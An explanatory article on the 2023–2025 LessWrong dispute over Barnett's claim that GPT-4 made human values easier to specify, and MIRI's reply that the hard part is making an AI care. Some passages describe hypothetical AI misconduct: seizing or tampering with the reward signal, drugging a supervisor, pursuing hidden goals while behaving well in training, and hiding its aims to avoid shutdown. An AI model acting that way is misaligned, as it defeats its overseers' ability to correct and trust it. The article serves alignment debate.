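# The 2023 dispute over whether language models refuted an earlier claim that specifying human values is hard

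## What was disputed in 2023 and the distinctions it turns on

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, even when the systems are more capable than the people who built them. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and which parts of it are hard. They often speak of "the hard part", meaning the part that must be solved before progress on the rest matters much. This way of speaking led to a dispute in 2023, when one side thought a new language model had shown that a part long supposed to be hard was fairly easy. The other side replied that its critics had misremembered which part was supposed to be hard.

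The earlier claims came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), MIRI introduced him as a research fellow and the leading researcher on "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe and good for people. Two colleagues argued alongside him. Nate Soares had written MIRI's paper on how machines might learn values, and Rob Bensinger had worked with both men on MIRI's introductory write-ups. Their critic was Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, the web forum that hosts Yudkowsky's early essays and where most of the argument took place.

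OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 set off the dispute. GPT-4 is a language model, trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It gave sensible answers to most everyday ethical questions, and it usually did what a user meant even where the literal wording allowed something else. Some readers thought this was exactly what MIRI had said would be hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued more narrowly that MIRI had expected it to be hard to write down a usable specification of human values, and that GPT-4 came close to supplying one. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that they had always thought the main difficulty was getting an AI to care about those values at all.

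### The burning building

Much of the argument goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You are carrying an Outcome Pump, a small time machine with no mind of its own. It keeps resetting time until an outcome you specified comes about, so from your point of view the outcome simply happens, by some physically possible route.

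You can also give each outcome its own reset probability, and the Pump will favour outcomes that are less likely to trigger a reset. If an outcome *o* would ordinarily have probability P(*o*), and you give it reset probability r(*o*), its new probability is proportional to P(*o*) × (1 − r(*o*)). For example, if you give a fair coin a 99% reset probability on heads and 1% on tails, heads has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails a weight of 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. You can do the same with quantities. If a machine pays out random sums of money, you can make the reset probability fall slightly as the sum rises, and the Pump will push towards the largest payout available even if you don't know how large that is.

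The Pump cannot take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of your mother, use the software to identify the rest of her body, and set the Pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. When you press Enter, the gas main explodes, destroying the building and throwing her broken body high into the air and far from where its centre was.

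A gas explosion is unlikely, but it moves a body further than any firefighter would, and you had asked only for distance. A human rescuer would never have considered an explosion. On Yudkowsky's account, the wish sounded safe because people leave out of their instructions anything they would never consider doing.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Its makers gave a very high reset probability to any future in which the user presses the button, expecting that the Pump would then avoid outcomes that upset anyone enough to press it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them before they can press it. This outcome also satisfies the settings, because the button was not pressed.

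If you patch the wish to rule out futures in which the building's materials scatter over a wide area, your mother may instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each further patch rules out some bad outcomes but leaves others possible, and you keep finding more things you care about. You want her alive, but also unburned, and preferably not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but you would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky also asks about trading her life against a convicted murderer's, or against every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, and that the only safe genie is one that already shares your standards of judgement. You would not need to word a wish carefully for such a genie, or even make one.

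Later writers used the story to explain AI. The web essay *Value is complex and fragile* presents the Outcome Pump as a better picture of advanced AI than the popular image of a super-butler. People came to disagree about whether the 2007 original was itself about AI. They also disagreed about the Outcome Pump's lack of an English interface, since GPT-4 takes English as input.

### The terms

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that an agent can pick the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), where U(*o*) is the number assigned to *o*. For example, a chess program might count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and choose the move with the best average result. The settings on the Outcome Pump similarly rank futures, and anything the user leaves out has no effect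 on the ranking.

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures what humans want. A cake recipe, for example, doesn't list squid or gamma radiation as things to leave out, because the cook already knows to omit them and a full list of exclusions would be endless. "Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Yudkowsky held that the complexity of a person's judgements is finite but large. In a 2024 comment, he suggested a few tens of thousands of bits, but added that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem.

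Researchers later split alignment into an outer and an inner problem. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that would be good if a system pursued it. A developer who rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt has failed at this, because the robot can earn the full reward by covering the camera. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system pursue that objective rather than another that fits its training equally well. For instance, a program trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner may instead learn to head for that corner.

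Barnett has described the burning-building story as an example of the outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky rejects that label because it was coined years after the story was written and because he does not think the alignment problem divides cleanly into outer and inner parts.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. A corrigible warehouse robot stops when its operator presses the stop button, even with half the boxes still to move, and does nothing beforehand to keep the operator away from the button. The Regret Button is a safeguard that doesn't ensure corrigibility. Its makers wanted the Pump to avoid giving people a reason to press the button, but they specified that nobody should press it, which the Pump can achieve either by pleasing the user or by killing her.

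### Knowing, judging and acting

Participants in the 2023 dispute often talked past one another because "having human values" can mean three things. First, an AI may understand human values, meaning it has an accurate internal model of what people want. Second, there may be an explicit function that people can query with a description of an outcome to get a verdict close to an ordinary person's. Third, an AI may act on human values, choosing its actions because they serve those values. MIRI's writers usually call this last property "caring", which here refers to what drives a system's choices and need not imply feelings.

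Suppose an AI controls the alarms, doors, lifts and sprinklers of a six-storey office block. A fire breaks out, and the manager tells the AI to evacuate the building.

Suppose first that the AI understands the people inside well enough to predict correctly that they would rather wait two minutes for a clear stairwell than run through smoke, and that they would be horrified to leave behind the colleague on the fourth floor who uses a wheelchair. The manager may still be unable to use this knowledge. It may be spread across billions of numerical parameters that no engineer knows how to read. If the manager asks which of two plans is better, the AI could stay silent or give a false answer. Barnett distinguished between a system knowing what people want and people having a dependable way to find out what it knows.

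Now suppose the engineers do have a dependable way to score evacuations. They can type in "everyone out in four minutes, three people crushed on the stairs" and get a low score, then type in "everyone out in nine minutes, nobody hurt" and get a high one. Over thousands of such cases, the scores match what ordinary people would say. Producing such a queryable function is what Barnett meant by value specification, which he also called value identification. But the software that runs the doors and alarms may not use this function. If its designers built it to reduce the number of people the motion sensors detect to zero as fast as possible, it will sound every alarm at once and send the whole crowd down the nearest staircase, even though the function would give that plan a very low score.

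The engineers might next train the controller on the function's scores. This would not guarantee that the controller acts on the values behind the scores. It might choose the nine-minute plan because that plan gets everyone out unhurt, or because it has learned to produce whatever earns a high score. In drills, both lead to the same choice. The two kinds of controller could behave identically for years and differ only when something unusual happens, such as a fire in which the injured are in a room without sensors. Good behaviour therefore does not by itself establish what a system is acting on, though the participants disagree about how much evidence it provides.

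These properties also don't build on one another in a fixed order. A good firefighter understands what the people in the building want and acts on it, even though nobody has ever written down the function that her decisions follow.

Yudkowsky draws a single distinction, between what a system believes and what it steers towards, and compares it to Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Barnett's queryable function doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is more than a belief inside a machine, because people can use it, but it doesn't require any machine to prefer the outcomes it scores highly. Several of Barnett's readers thought he was writing about understanding, and answered that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work) would understand people. Barnett added to the difficulty when he also pointed out that GPT-4 carries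 out instructions as intended, which is a claim about behaviour and comes close to the third property.

### Chronology

The exchange ran for almost two years, from spring 2023 to early 2025.

- 20 April 2023: Barnett posts a short version of his argument on his LessWrong page, about five weeks after the release of GPT-4.
- 27 September 2023: The burning-building story reaches a new audience as a YouTube film, Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).
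- 5 October 2023: Barnett publishes the full argument. The first replies arrive within two hours, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all join the discussion.
- 15 February 2024: In a long comment beneath his own parable, Yudkowsky writes that it concerns how much information has to get into a system's preferences, and that he never expected a superintelligence to lack that information.
- May 2024: Yudkowsky adds a preface to the parable to the same effect, noting that its central example is not an AI.
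- 17 to 19 October 2024: Barnett takes issue with the preface, and he and Yudkowsky argue the matter again in the comments there.
- End of 2024: Barnett's post becomes eligible for LessWrong's annual review, in which users look back at posts from the previous year. The site publishes the voting results on 6 February 2025.

In a review, Seth Herd, a LessWrong contributor, called the post "extremely important but not well executed" and thought its confrontational tone had probably helped to stall the discussion. Another reviewer thought much of the early commentary had attacked claims Barnett never made. In his retrospective, Barnett stood by the content but regretted his careless wording. He restated his point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, whereas older thought experiments had imagined a machine pursuing a flawed goal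 to its literal extreme.

Both central texts have changed since people first argued over them. The parable now opens with a preface written about sixteen years after the story. Barnett later added a paragraph to his text that distinguishes understanding values from specifying them. When a commenter asked about the addition, he acknowledged it and pointed out that the version his critics answered had already described GPT-4 as giving its verdicts openly, not just knowing right from wrong in some inaccessible way.

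## Barnett's argument that language models made values easier to specify

Barnett's post of October 2023 is long and has many footnotes, but its argument takes only a few steps:

1. MIRI's writers thought two tasks would be hard. One was specifying an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person does. The other was getting an AI to care about maximising that function.
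2. GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least when someone describes the outcomes in text.
3. It gives these verdicts openly, so people can read them and put them to use.
4. It also generally does what its users intend, even when their literal words would allow something else.
5. Therefore, specifying a human value function is easier than MIRI's writers made it out to be.
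6. Therefore, they should now think that alignment is easier than they used to.

Barnett supported his first premise, a historical claim, with quotations from old MIRI talks and papers, but his critics disputed his reading of them. He explained that he counted two tasks rather than one because someone can fail to follow your instructions in at least two ways. The instructions may not capture what you want, which is the only way the Outcome Pump fails, or the person may understand them and not want to obey.

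You can put the same story to GPT-4. If you say that you want your mother out of a burning building, describe the gas explosion, and ask whether this is what you wanted, it will answer no and probably explain why. It will do the same for the fall from the second-storey window, and nobody has to list these cases in advance.

Barnett wrote that GPT-4 was probably on a path towards an adequate solution to the problem of specifying human values, where "adequate" meant about as good as humans. Several critics thought this standard far too low. Barnett expected the next few models, which would handle images and other inputs as well as text, to remove almost all of the remaining faults. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do.

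### What he did not claim

The post now opens with a warning that Barnett is not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values, an accusation he called a strawman. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone had solved alignment.

Barnett's view of inner alignment was less settled. He told one critic that it seemed to be the hard part of the problem, and that a complete solution would probably require researchers to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, which they were not close to doing. He told another reader that he was uncertain whether inner alignment was difficult at all, because there was little strong evidence either way. His argument is consistent with both answers because it is only about specifying values.

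He also accepted that human values are complex. He thought this meant an AI has to learn them from data, because no programmer could write them all down. In his view, this complexity rules out "extremely naive approaches" but is little evidence of whether alignment is hard for systems that learn from data anyway. He did not dispute the related thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in specifying it could ruin the result. For example, an AI with every human value except an objection to murder could still cause a catastrophe. Barnett thought the thesis might well be true even if values had become easy to specify.

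### Why the verdicts have to be readable

Without the claim that GPT-4 gives its verdicts openly, Barnett's argument becomes the one he disowned, which relies only on the AI understanding values. An AI that understands values might still lie or stay silent when asked about them, as in the office block example. Barnett thought GPT-4 was new because people could ask it about an outcome and get a usable answer.

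Barnett gave his clearest explanation of why this matters in October 2024, in the comments under Yudkowsky's parable. He imagined a function that takes a state of the world and returns a number for how good it is, and whose numbers are reliable in practice. With that function, you would have to get an AI to care about the function's output, which a line of code can refer to, rather than about everything people value, which is a very complicated target. He thought this almost completely sidestepped the argument that alignment is hard because values are complex. Yudkowsky replied that the full complexity still has to end up inside the AI's preferences, however you refer to it.

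One commenter objected to the word "transparent" because GPT-4 consists of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, and being able to run it doesn't make it transparent. This is a fair complaint about the inner workings, but Barnett only needs the answers to be readable. However, if nobody can read the inner workings, the only reason to trust the answers is that they have been sensible so far.

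Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, thought this made the historical charge oddly specific. To be wrong in the way Barnett described, MIRI would have had to predict that it would be hard to build an AI with both GPT-4's understanding of values and its willingness to answer honestly. Langosco couldn't find such a prediction in any of the posts Barnett cited. Barnett answered that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact prediction, because it had said that specifying values would be hard, and an honest model with good judgement is a specification.

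Another commenter argued that GPT-4 was honest, since it wasn't clever enough to keep up a pretence while waiting for a chance to act against people. I think this is persuasive for GPT-4, but it becomes less persuasive as models become more capable. Barnett's argument also relies on those later models, because they are the ones he expected people to use as a value function.

### Linch's hundred-line program

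Many readers found the post hard to follow. Linch, a LessWrong contributor, tried to restate it in a comment, and Barnett endorsed the restatement with the one caveat that he was making no claim about fragility.

Linch imagines someone in 2000 or 2010 who doesn't know how complex human values are. The shortest way to specify them might be anything from a brief mathematical statement to a simulation of a large group of people deliberating with one another, where one small mistake would destroy nearly everything of value. If somebody in 2000 found a 100-line Python program that specified human values perfectly, you would conclude that values are much less complex than they might have been. If you could also solve inner alignment, you could train a superintelligence to optimise whatever the program scores highly.

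According to Linch, people in 2023 have a looser version of this program somewhere in the weights of GPT-4 (the numbers that training adjusts). It is far longer than 100 lines and imperfect, roughly matching the understanding of values of a person at about the 85th percentile. It holds up against almost any change in the question that comes up in practice, unless someone deliberately tries to break it. GPT-4 represents a great deal besides human values, so the part that represents values must be simpler than the whole. Linch concluded that values are probably not much more complex than GPT-4, and possibly a good deal simpler.

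This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Write V for a function that gives verdicts of GPT-4's quality, M for the model itself, and K for the length of the shortest program that computes something. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V given M).

The last term is the length of the shortest program that computes V when it can call the model. It is small, because the program only has to send GPT-4 a description of an outcome and ask how good it is. But K(M) could be as large as the weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, or trillions of bits. Yudkowsky's guess for the complexity of values was a few tens of thousands of bits, so finding that values fit inside GPT-4 doesn't contradict him.

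Another reader made a similar point by comparing GPT-4 with the human genome. Yudkowsky had traced human values back to the genome, which would make them much less complex than the genome, and this reader estimated that GPT-4 was about a thousand times the genome's size. On that view, it would be surprising if a very small model represented human values accurately, but not if GPT-4 did.

Linch also inferred that a perfect description of values shouldn't be very complex, because the existing description is so good. That doesn't follow either, because a good approximation can be far shorter than a perfect description, and most of the perfect description's length may be needed for the cases the approximation gets wrong.

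Barnett's reply to the genome comment moved his argument away from simplicity. He said his main point had always been that people now have an explicit representation of human values, not that values are simple. This representation takes little compute to run, and developers can use it directly, for example to give an AI accurate feedback during training. In terms of the formula, he cares about the program that can call GPT-4, not GPT-4's size. This version survives the objection about size, but it depends on what people can do with the representation.

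Martin Randall, another commenter, said that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, but that using an unaligned one to do so would be fatal. They didn't know whether human ingenuity and safe tools could do the job first. He considered GPT-4 a safe tool that does it reasonably well. Randall thought this was real progress on a small part of the problem, and estimated that Barnett had dealt with about half of one of the 43 reasons Yudkowsky had published for expecting alignment to fail.

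### Using the model as a judge

Several people asked Barnett what anyone would do with such a value function. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote out a plan and asked whether it was what Barnett had in mind:

1. Ask a capable language model whether a given outcome is good or bad.
2. Use its answers as a reward model, which scores another AI's work and so supplies the signal that trains it.
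3. Train an agent on many tasks this way, perhaps starting from a copy of the same language model so that both have the same concepts.
4. Assume a solution to inner alignment, and fix the remaining bugs.

In the earlier office block example, the judge would receive a description of each simulated evacuation drill, and training would adjust the controller towards whatever scored well. Nobody would have to write a formula that weighs evacuation time against injuries.

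Barnett said that this was basically his proposal, though the engineering would change it in ways nobody could predict, and he hoped someone would find a better plan. He put the chance that the general strategy would work to his satisfaction at more than 50%. It isn't clear whether this figure assumes that inner alignment is solved, which the plan lists as a step. If it does, we can infer little from it about the overall chance of success.

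Kokotajlo pressed him on that step, because "a solution to inner alignment" could mean three things. The agent might learn to seek outcomes that the judge scores highly, which would give it a reason to tamper with the judge. It might seek outcomes that the judge would score highly if the judge were working normally. Or it might seek outcomes that really are good for people. Barnett meant the second, which removes the incentive to tamper.

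Kokotajlo was still sceptical. Suppose the agent reads a research paper describing a harmful text that the judge, for some odd reason, scores very highly. The judge is working normally, so an agent with Barnett's intended objective would start producing that text, even after training had ended. Kokotajlo also thought that training an AI to keep exactly the right objective in unfamiliar situations sounded like the whole alignment problem, and the plan assumes this has already been done.

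The judge also receives only descriptions. David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot. A robot can affect the world in many more ways, so it has more chances to exploit any small difference between its values and ours. Linch was more optimistic and doubted that much of what people value gets lost when they put it into words.

Barnett left several problems open. He thought a good reward model and a solution to inner alignment would bring developers close to an aligned AI of roughly human level, which was his immediate target. To make superintelligence go well, they would also need scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI work they can't easily check. One reason was that a specification of values about as good as a human's might have strange flaws that appear only when a very capable system optimises it to the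 extreme. He hoped millions of aligned human-level AIs would help with this. He also listed catastrophic bugs in the systems and the gradual drift of values through evolution and cultural change among the remaining problems.

A year later, Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to produce the scores. If a person produces them by pressing a button, an AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that he was more optimistic about keeping the supervisor in control, because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and developers can use tools that pursue no goals of their own to help monitor the AI.

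### Phoning a friend

The best-known objection to the proposal came from an exchange about program length. A commenter had summarised Barnett's position as the claim that very short code can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what's good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Bensinger replied that code which dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up what's good is also very short. Nobody thinks telephones solve part of the alignment problem, and phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. So anyone who thinks GPT-4 is a reason for much greater optimism has to explain what it adds.

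The objection works against any argument that rests only on the length of the code, because people have always been able to specify human judgement briefly by pointing to a human. Those who replied therefore looked for differences between a model and a person on the phone.

One commenter listed several problems with having an AI call a person for advice. The person doesn't know the background to the decision, and the AI couldn't explain all of it over the phone. The person is also slower and less intelligent than the AI, so consulting them on every decision would be impractical. A language model built into the AI has none of these problems, since it can draw on the same knowledge and follow the same train of thought. The commenter compared it to calling someone as clever as you are who is plugged directly into your brain, but admitted that developers can't yet steer or interpret language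 models well enough to build such a system reliably.

Other replies were about speed and scale. A model can give training feedback much faster and for much longer than a human adviser can. For example, suppose that training an agent takes 100 million verdicts and a person needs one minute for each. One person would need about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work. A company could hire thousands of people instead, but that would be very expensive, and they would have to repeat the work for the next agent.

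The critic who had objected to the word "transparent" didn't think this mattered much. The critic agreed that a model's ratings are cheap and quick, and that you can repeat a query exactly, which you can't do with a person. But none of this is reassuring if the ratings aren't good enough, and the critic suspected that anyone whose method needs more ratings than humans can supply is using the wrong method.

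Bensinger asked what benefit Barnett expected from an AI that could match human moral reasoning, given that humans can already do it. Barnett replied that he was arguing that the task had turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers had suggested, not that it would help with alignment, although it might. That answer leaves his claim about the past intact but makes it harder to argue that easier specification makes alignment easier. He later described GPT-4 as a source of clear and accurate training feedback, which answers the objection better because people reached by telephone couldn't provide that feedback at a comparable price.

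### From judging to doing

The proposal uses a language model as a judge for some other system. One commenter pointed out that the argument can also be read without a separate system. On that reading, a well-trained language model given tools will generally use them in line with common-sense morality. The commenter suspected that this was the main intuition behind Barnett's post.

Barnett's restatement at the end of 2024 supports that reading because it emphasises behaviour. He thought it had been a mistake to answer MIRI in MIRI's own terms. He had already written in October that if he had been making a general case for optimism, he would have said less about history and pointed out that GPT-4 seems to try to do what you tell it.

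He made the same case at greater length in a separate exchange with Kokotajlo. He argued that language models let people shut them down and don't pursue long-term goals unless developers train them to. They also carry out requests because that is what they do, not as a step in a plan to gain power. Around 2015, many people had expected all of this to be hard to achieve in a general AI. He didn't think the problem was solved, and he accepted that it might become very difficult above some level of intelligence, but he thought the evidence justified a significant change of mind.

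This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to build a value function, so the telephone objection doesn't apply to it. It is more vulnerable to Kokotajlo's reply that an AI too weak to seize power might behave well whatever its values are. He described the models of the time as only "a tiny bit agentic", meaning that they were poor at pursuing goals over long periods, and said they weren't the kind of system he had been worried about.

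Barnett agreed that language models were not yet very agentic. He expected them to become significantly more agentic over the next few years, as developers used 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power, and to stay about as corrigible. Kokotajlo thought developers' current methods for making models corrigible probably wouldn't work on much more agentic systems. He wanted to find a bet that would settle the matter, but doubted that their forecasts would differ before it was too late to act on the result. Barnett said that with timelines that short, he would rather just wait.

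## The reply that the hard part was always making an AI care

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all thought Barnett had misidentified the hard part. In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting something as simple as whether a person would give an answer a thumbs-up. He thought anyone whose close reading of his old essays suggested otherwise had misread them and should start again. He expected the hard part to be getting an AI to want what people want.

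### Prediction and preference

The reply relies on Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system believes and what it steers towards. He thinks that, in theory, it is straightforward to make an AI's beliefs, or predictive model, accurate, but hard to shape its preferences. In 2024 he compared this to the distinction between "is" and "ought", which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that you can't derive what ought to happen from facts alone. For example, a forecast of rain gives you no reason to take an umbrella unless you also want to stay dry.

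The same divide appears in the formula for expected utility, where P represents the agent's beliefs and U its preferences. If you swap the numbers that the chess program assigns to a win and a loss, it will play to lose. It will play just as skilfully, because its predictions of where moves lead are still correct, and teaching it more chess will never swap the numbers back.

On this view, GPT-4's sensible verdicts on the burning building show that its P is good, but they are little help in working out how to give a superintelligence the right U. Yudkowsky compared the progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Smoother bearings might well help such a machine if you could build one. But bearings are much easier to improve than the rest of the machine, and better ones shouldn't make you much more hopeful about perpetual motion.

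The analogy clarifies his position but does not support it. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, so we know in advance that better parts won't help. Nobody in the dispute had shown anything comparable about alignment. If the remaining work were difficult but possible, getting a good part that used to be missing would justify some extra hope.

Yudkowsky also suggested why so many people had read him differently. Machine learning researchers work very hard to make their systems predict people accurately, so they think he is belittling their work when he calls this the shallow end of the problem. He admitted that he had not foreseen GPT-4, so his older explanations did not warn that a machine might one day answer moral questions well without settling the problem he had in mind.

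### What 13,333 bits measure

Barnett had treated the complexity of value as a reason MIRI thought values were hard to specify. Yudkowsky said this skipped a step. In his account, complexity measures how much information has to get into the AI's preferences, not how hard it is for the AI to learn that information.

His 2024 comment put an illustrative figure on it: "13,333 bits or whatever". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If human values take 13,333 bits to describe, there are 2^13,333 possible settings of the preferences, and only one is right. Suppose an AI's preferences were drawn blindly from these settings. The chance of hitting the right one would be

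2^−13,333 ≈ 2 × 10^−4,014.

This is the chance of correctly calling 13,333 tosses of a fair coin in a row. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Developers train an AI rather than choosing its preferences at random, and each piece of training data rules out some of the settings. Yudkowsky didn't suggest otherwise. For the purposes of the parable, he even allowed that filling in the preferences might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers, which would take one person about 37 hours at ten seconds each. The figure therefore shows that an AI won't end up with human values by accident, not that alignment is hard. Somebody has to supply the information and make sure it reaches the preferences.

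This also explains why Yudkowsky thought anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose about the same problem. Even with a hundred bits, the chance of guessing them all correctly is only about 1 in 10^30, and even a billion bits is only 125 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. Across the whole range, the difficulty depends on how reliably training can put the information where it needs to go.

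A second calculation shows how complexity and reliability interact. Suppose human values have 500 parts, and training has a 99% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 500 right is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If the chance for each part rises to 99.99%, the chance of getting them all right rises to about 95%. So 500 parts are hardly a problem for a very reliable method, but a slightly less reliable one will almost certainly get some of them wrong. Bensinger made the same point when he called complexity a multiplier on the difficulty of instilling the right preferences. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though, and one of Bensinger's critics later attacked a very similar assumption.

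### Why reality corrects beliefs but not preferences

One commenter asked MIRI's side why training should be less reliable for preferences than for beliefs. The commenter argued that if a model can find the target when you ask it to, acquiring the target should be about as easy, so complexity can't be the obstacle.

Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. Psychology, astrophysics and economics all require good reasoning, so a reasoning flaw that stops an AI from learning one of them will probably lead to wrong predictions in the others too. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make an AI any worse at astrophysics.

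In the office block, an AI that wrongly believes a lift is working will find out when it sends people to the lift and nobody comes out at the bottom. But if the AI correctly predicts that the colleague in the wheelchair will be left behind, and doesn't care, nothing it observes will show it a mistake, because its prediction was right.

The difference also affects how much developers have to specify. They can get an AI to form an accurate picture of the world economy by giving it good habits of reasoning and enough knowledge to get started, and it works out the complicated part for itself. This shortcut wouldn't make an AI *value* some complicated state of the economy, because good reasoning doesn't lead to any particular goal. Bensinger thought human values were an accident of how people evolved, much like his own taste for vanilla ice cream, which he wouldn't expect every advanced alien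 species to share.

To make the argument concrete, he imagined trying to build a smarter-than-human AI that plays Atari games well and has the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe. He accepted that training can push an AI in that direction, but said there were several ways in which reality still wouldn't bite back:

- **The wrong goal can produce the right behaviour.** The AI might want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and believe that it will get further if it makes diamonds for now, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. Training has no way to favour an AI that really wants diamonds over this one.
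- **Abilities help one another, but they don't help the goal.** Whatever makes the AI better at some Atari games will tend to make it better at others. It won't tend to make the AI care more about diamonds.
- **Half of a goal doesn't attract the other half.** If training leaves the AI with a fondness for carbon atoms, that fondness creates no pressure to acquire the rest of the goal. An AI with half of the abilities it needs, by contrast, will tend to want the others.

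He added that some mistakes can't be used for training, because if an AI destroyed the world, nobody would be left to give it negative feedback.

### What a loss function can correct

The commenter 1a3orn replied that Bensinger's contrast holds only for some ways of training. Developers choose what goes into the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. If half of the training examples reward correct predictions and the other half reward doing the right thing, then training penalises wrong behaviour as much as wrong predictions.

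1a3orn particularly doubted the claim that learning half of a goal doesn't lead a model to learn the rest. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes become finer, and so does the feedback. A model that has learned never to lie will lose points on examples where it is acceptable to lie to Nazis. A walking robot similarly learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly. Under this kind of training, the parts of a value aren't independent, because trainers can keep working on the parts the model gets wrong. 1a3orn also thought that training a model not to hurl coffee across the kitchen at someone who asked for a cup would help teach it not to kill everyone when asked for a cure for cancer, because both involve the same kind of refusal.

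This seems right but incomplete. It greatly weakens Bensinger's claim about half-learned goals, at least where people can recognise a mistake and penalise it. It also weakens his point about Atari games. Skill at the games won't make an AI love diamonds, but developers can train for that separately.

The AI that wants digits of pi is much harder to deal with, because a loss function scores behaviour and this AI behaves exactly as a diamond-lover would. Adding more examples doesn't help if the AI gives the expected answer to all of them. 1a3orn's reply also doesn't cover cases where trainers can't tell good behaviour from bad. 1a3orn anticipated this and guessed that MIRI would say the method works for "shallow, relatively stupid AIs" but breaks down for systems whose reasoning people can no longer assess, or which act in situations far from the training data. 1a3orn wrote a row of question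 marks where the reason for the breakdown should have gone.

The world also keeps correcting an AI's beliefs after training ends, even if nobody has noticed the errors, whereas the loss function that shapes its goals penalises only what its designers thought to penalise, and only during training. Another commenter, Thoth Hermes, pointed out that other people are part of reality too, and may shut down or modify an AI whose goals they dislike. This is a real form of correction, but it depends on people noticing the problem while they can still act, and it gives a clever AI a reason to hide what it wants.

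Bensinger's remaining argument is therefore narrower than his slogan. Even training that penalises bad behaviour in great detail can't directly penalise a bad motive that produces good behaviour. How often training produces such motives is a separate question. One commenter suggested that it depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with other goals that would fit the same training.

### Whether the divide exists inside a language model

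The MIRI reply assumes that you can tell whether a model only predicts human preferences or also shares them. Several readers doubted that you could do this for GPT-4. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences, and what observation would count against the claim. This reader thought that developers' ability to steer a model's behaviour, for instance by making it flatter users less, was real evidence that they have some control over its motivations.

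Another commenter thought that predicting and fulfilling are nearly the same thing in GPT-4, since it fulfils a request by predicting a suitable response. The commenter suggested that people are similar, since children learn morality partly by predicting how others will react to their actions and letting those predictions guide their choices.

Stephen McAleese gave an example of how knowledge learned through prediction can become part of the signal that trains another model. OpenAI researchers built a reward model for summaries by starting from a language model, adding a small new layer that outputs a single number, and training the result to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. But the example doesn't show that a model trained on that signal ends up preferring good summaries to high scores.

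Max H, a commenter who leaned towards MIRI's view, doubted that GPT-4 had anything worth calling a motivational system. He gave the example of a user asking for the recipe for a dangerous chemical. The model writes one word at a time, and its answer depends mostly on whether the first word is "Sorry" or "Here". The computation that chooses between them has to fit into a single pass through the network and leave enough room for the ability to write either answer, since people who trick the model into complying do get the recipe. A human might wonder who was asking, think through the consequences, decide, and reconsider before speaking.

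His argument was reasonable for GPT-4 but fits newer models poorly. Since 2024, developers have released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model no longer has to decide whether to refuse in one pass. It can now consider who is asking and what might happen, at least in writing. Max H had allowed for something like this, since he thought that agents built by running a model repeatedly came closer to having preferences than the model did on its own.

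Vojta Kovařík strongly agreed with MIRI that the problem had never been about prediction, but he granted the point about GPT-4. In his view, current language models do care about our preferences, and the problem is to get powerful AIs to care about them robustly. Such an AI must not also care about other things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It must carry its values over to new situations correctly, so that it doesn't end up merely seeking human approval. Its values must also hold up under much more optimisation, for example when someone runs it as an agent for a long time. He said he would change his mind if there were language models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

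Kovařík's version is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require deciding whether GPT-4 really has preferences. It also concedes something, because if today's models care a little, then training has put at least some of the required information into what they care about. The argument is then about how well it will stay there.

### A simulator with nothing to point at

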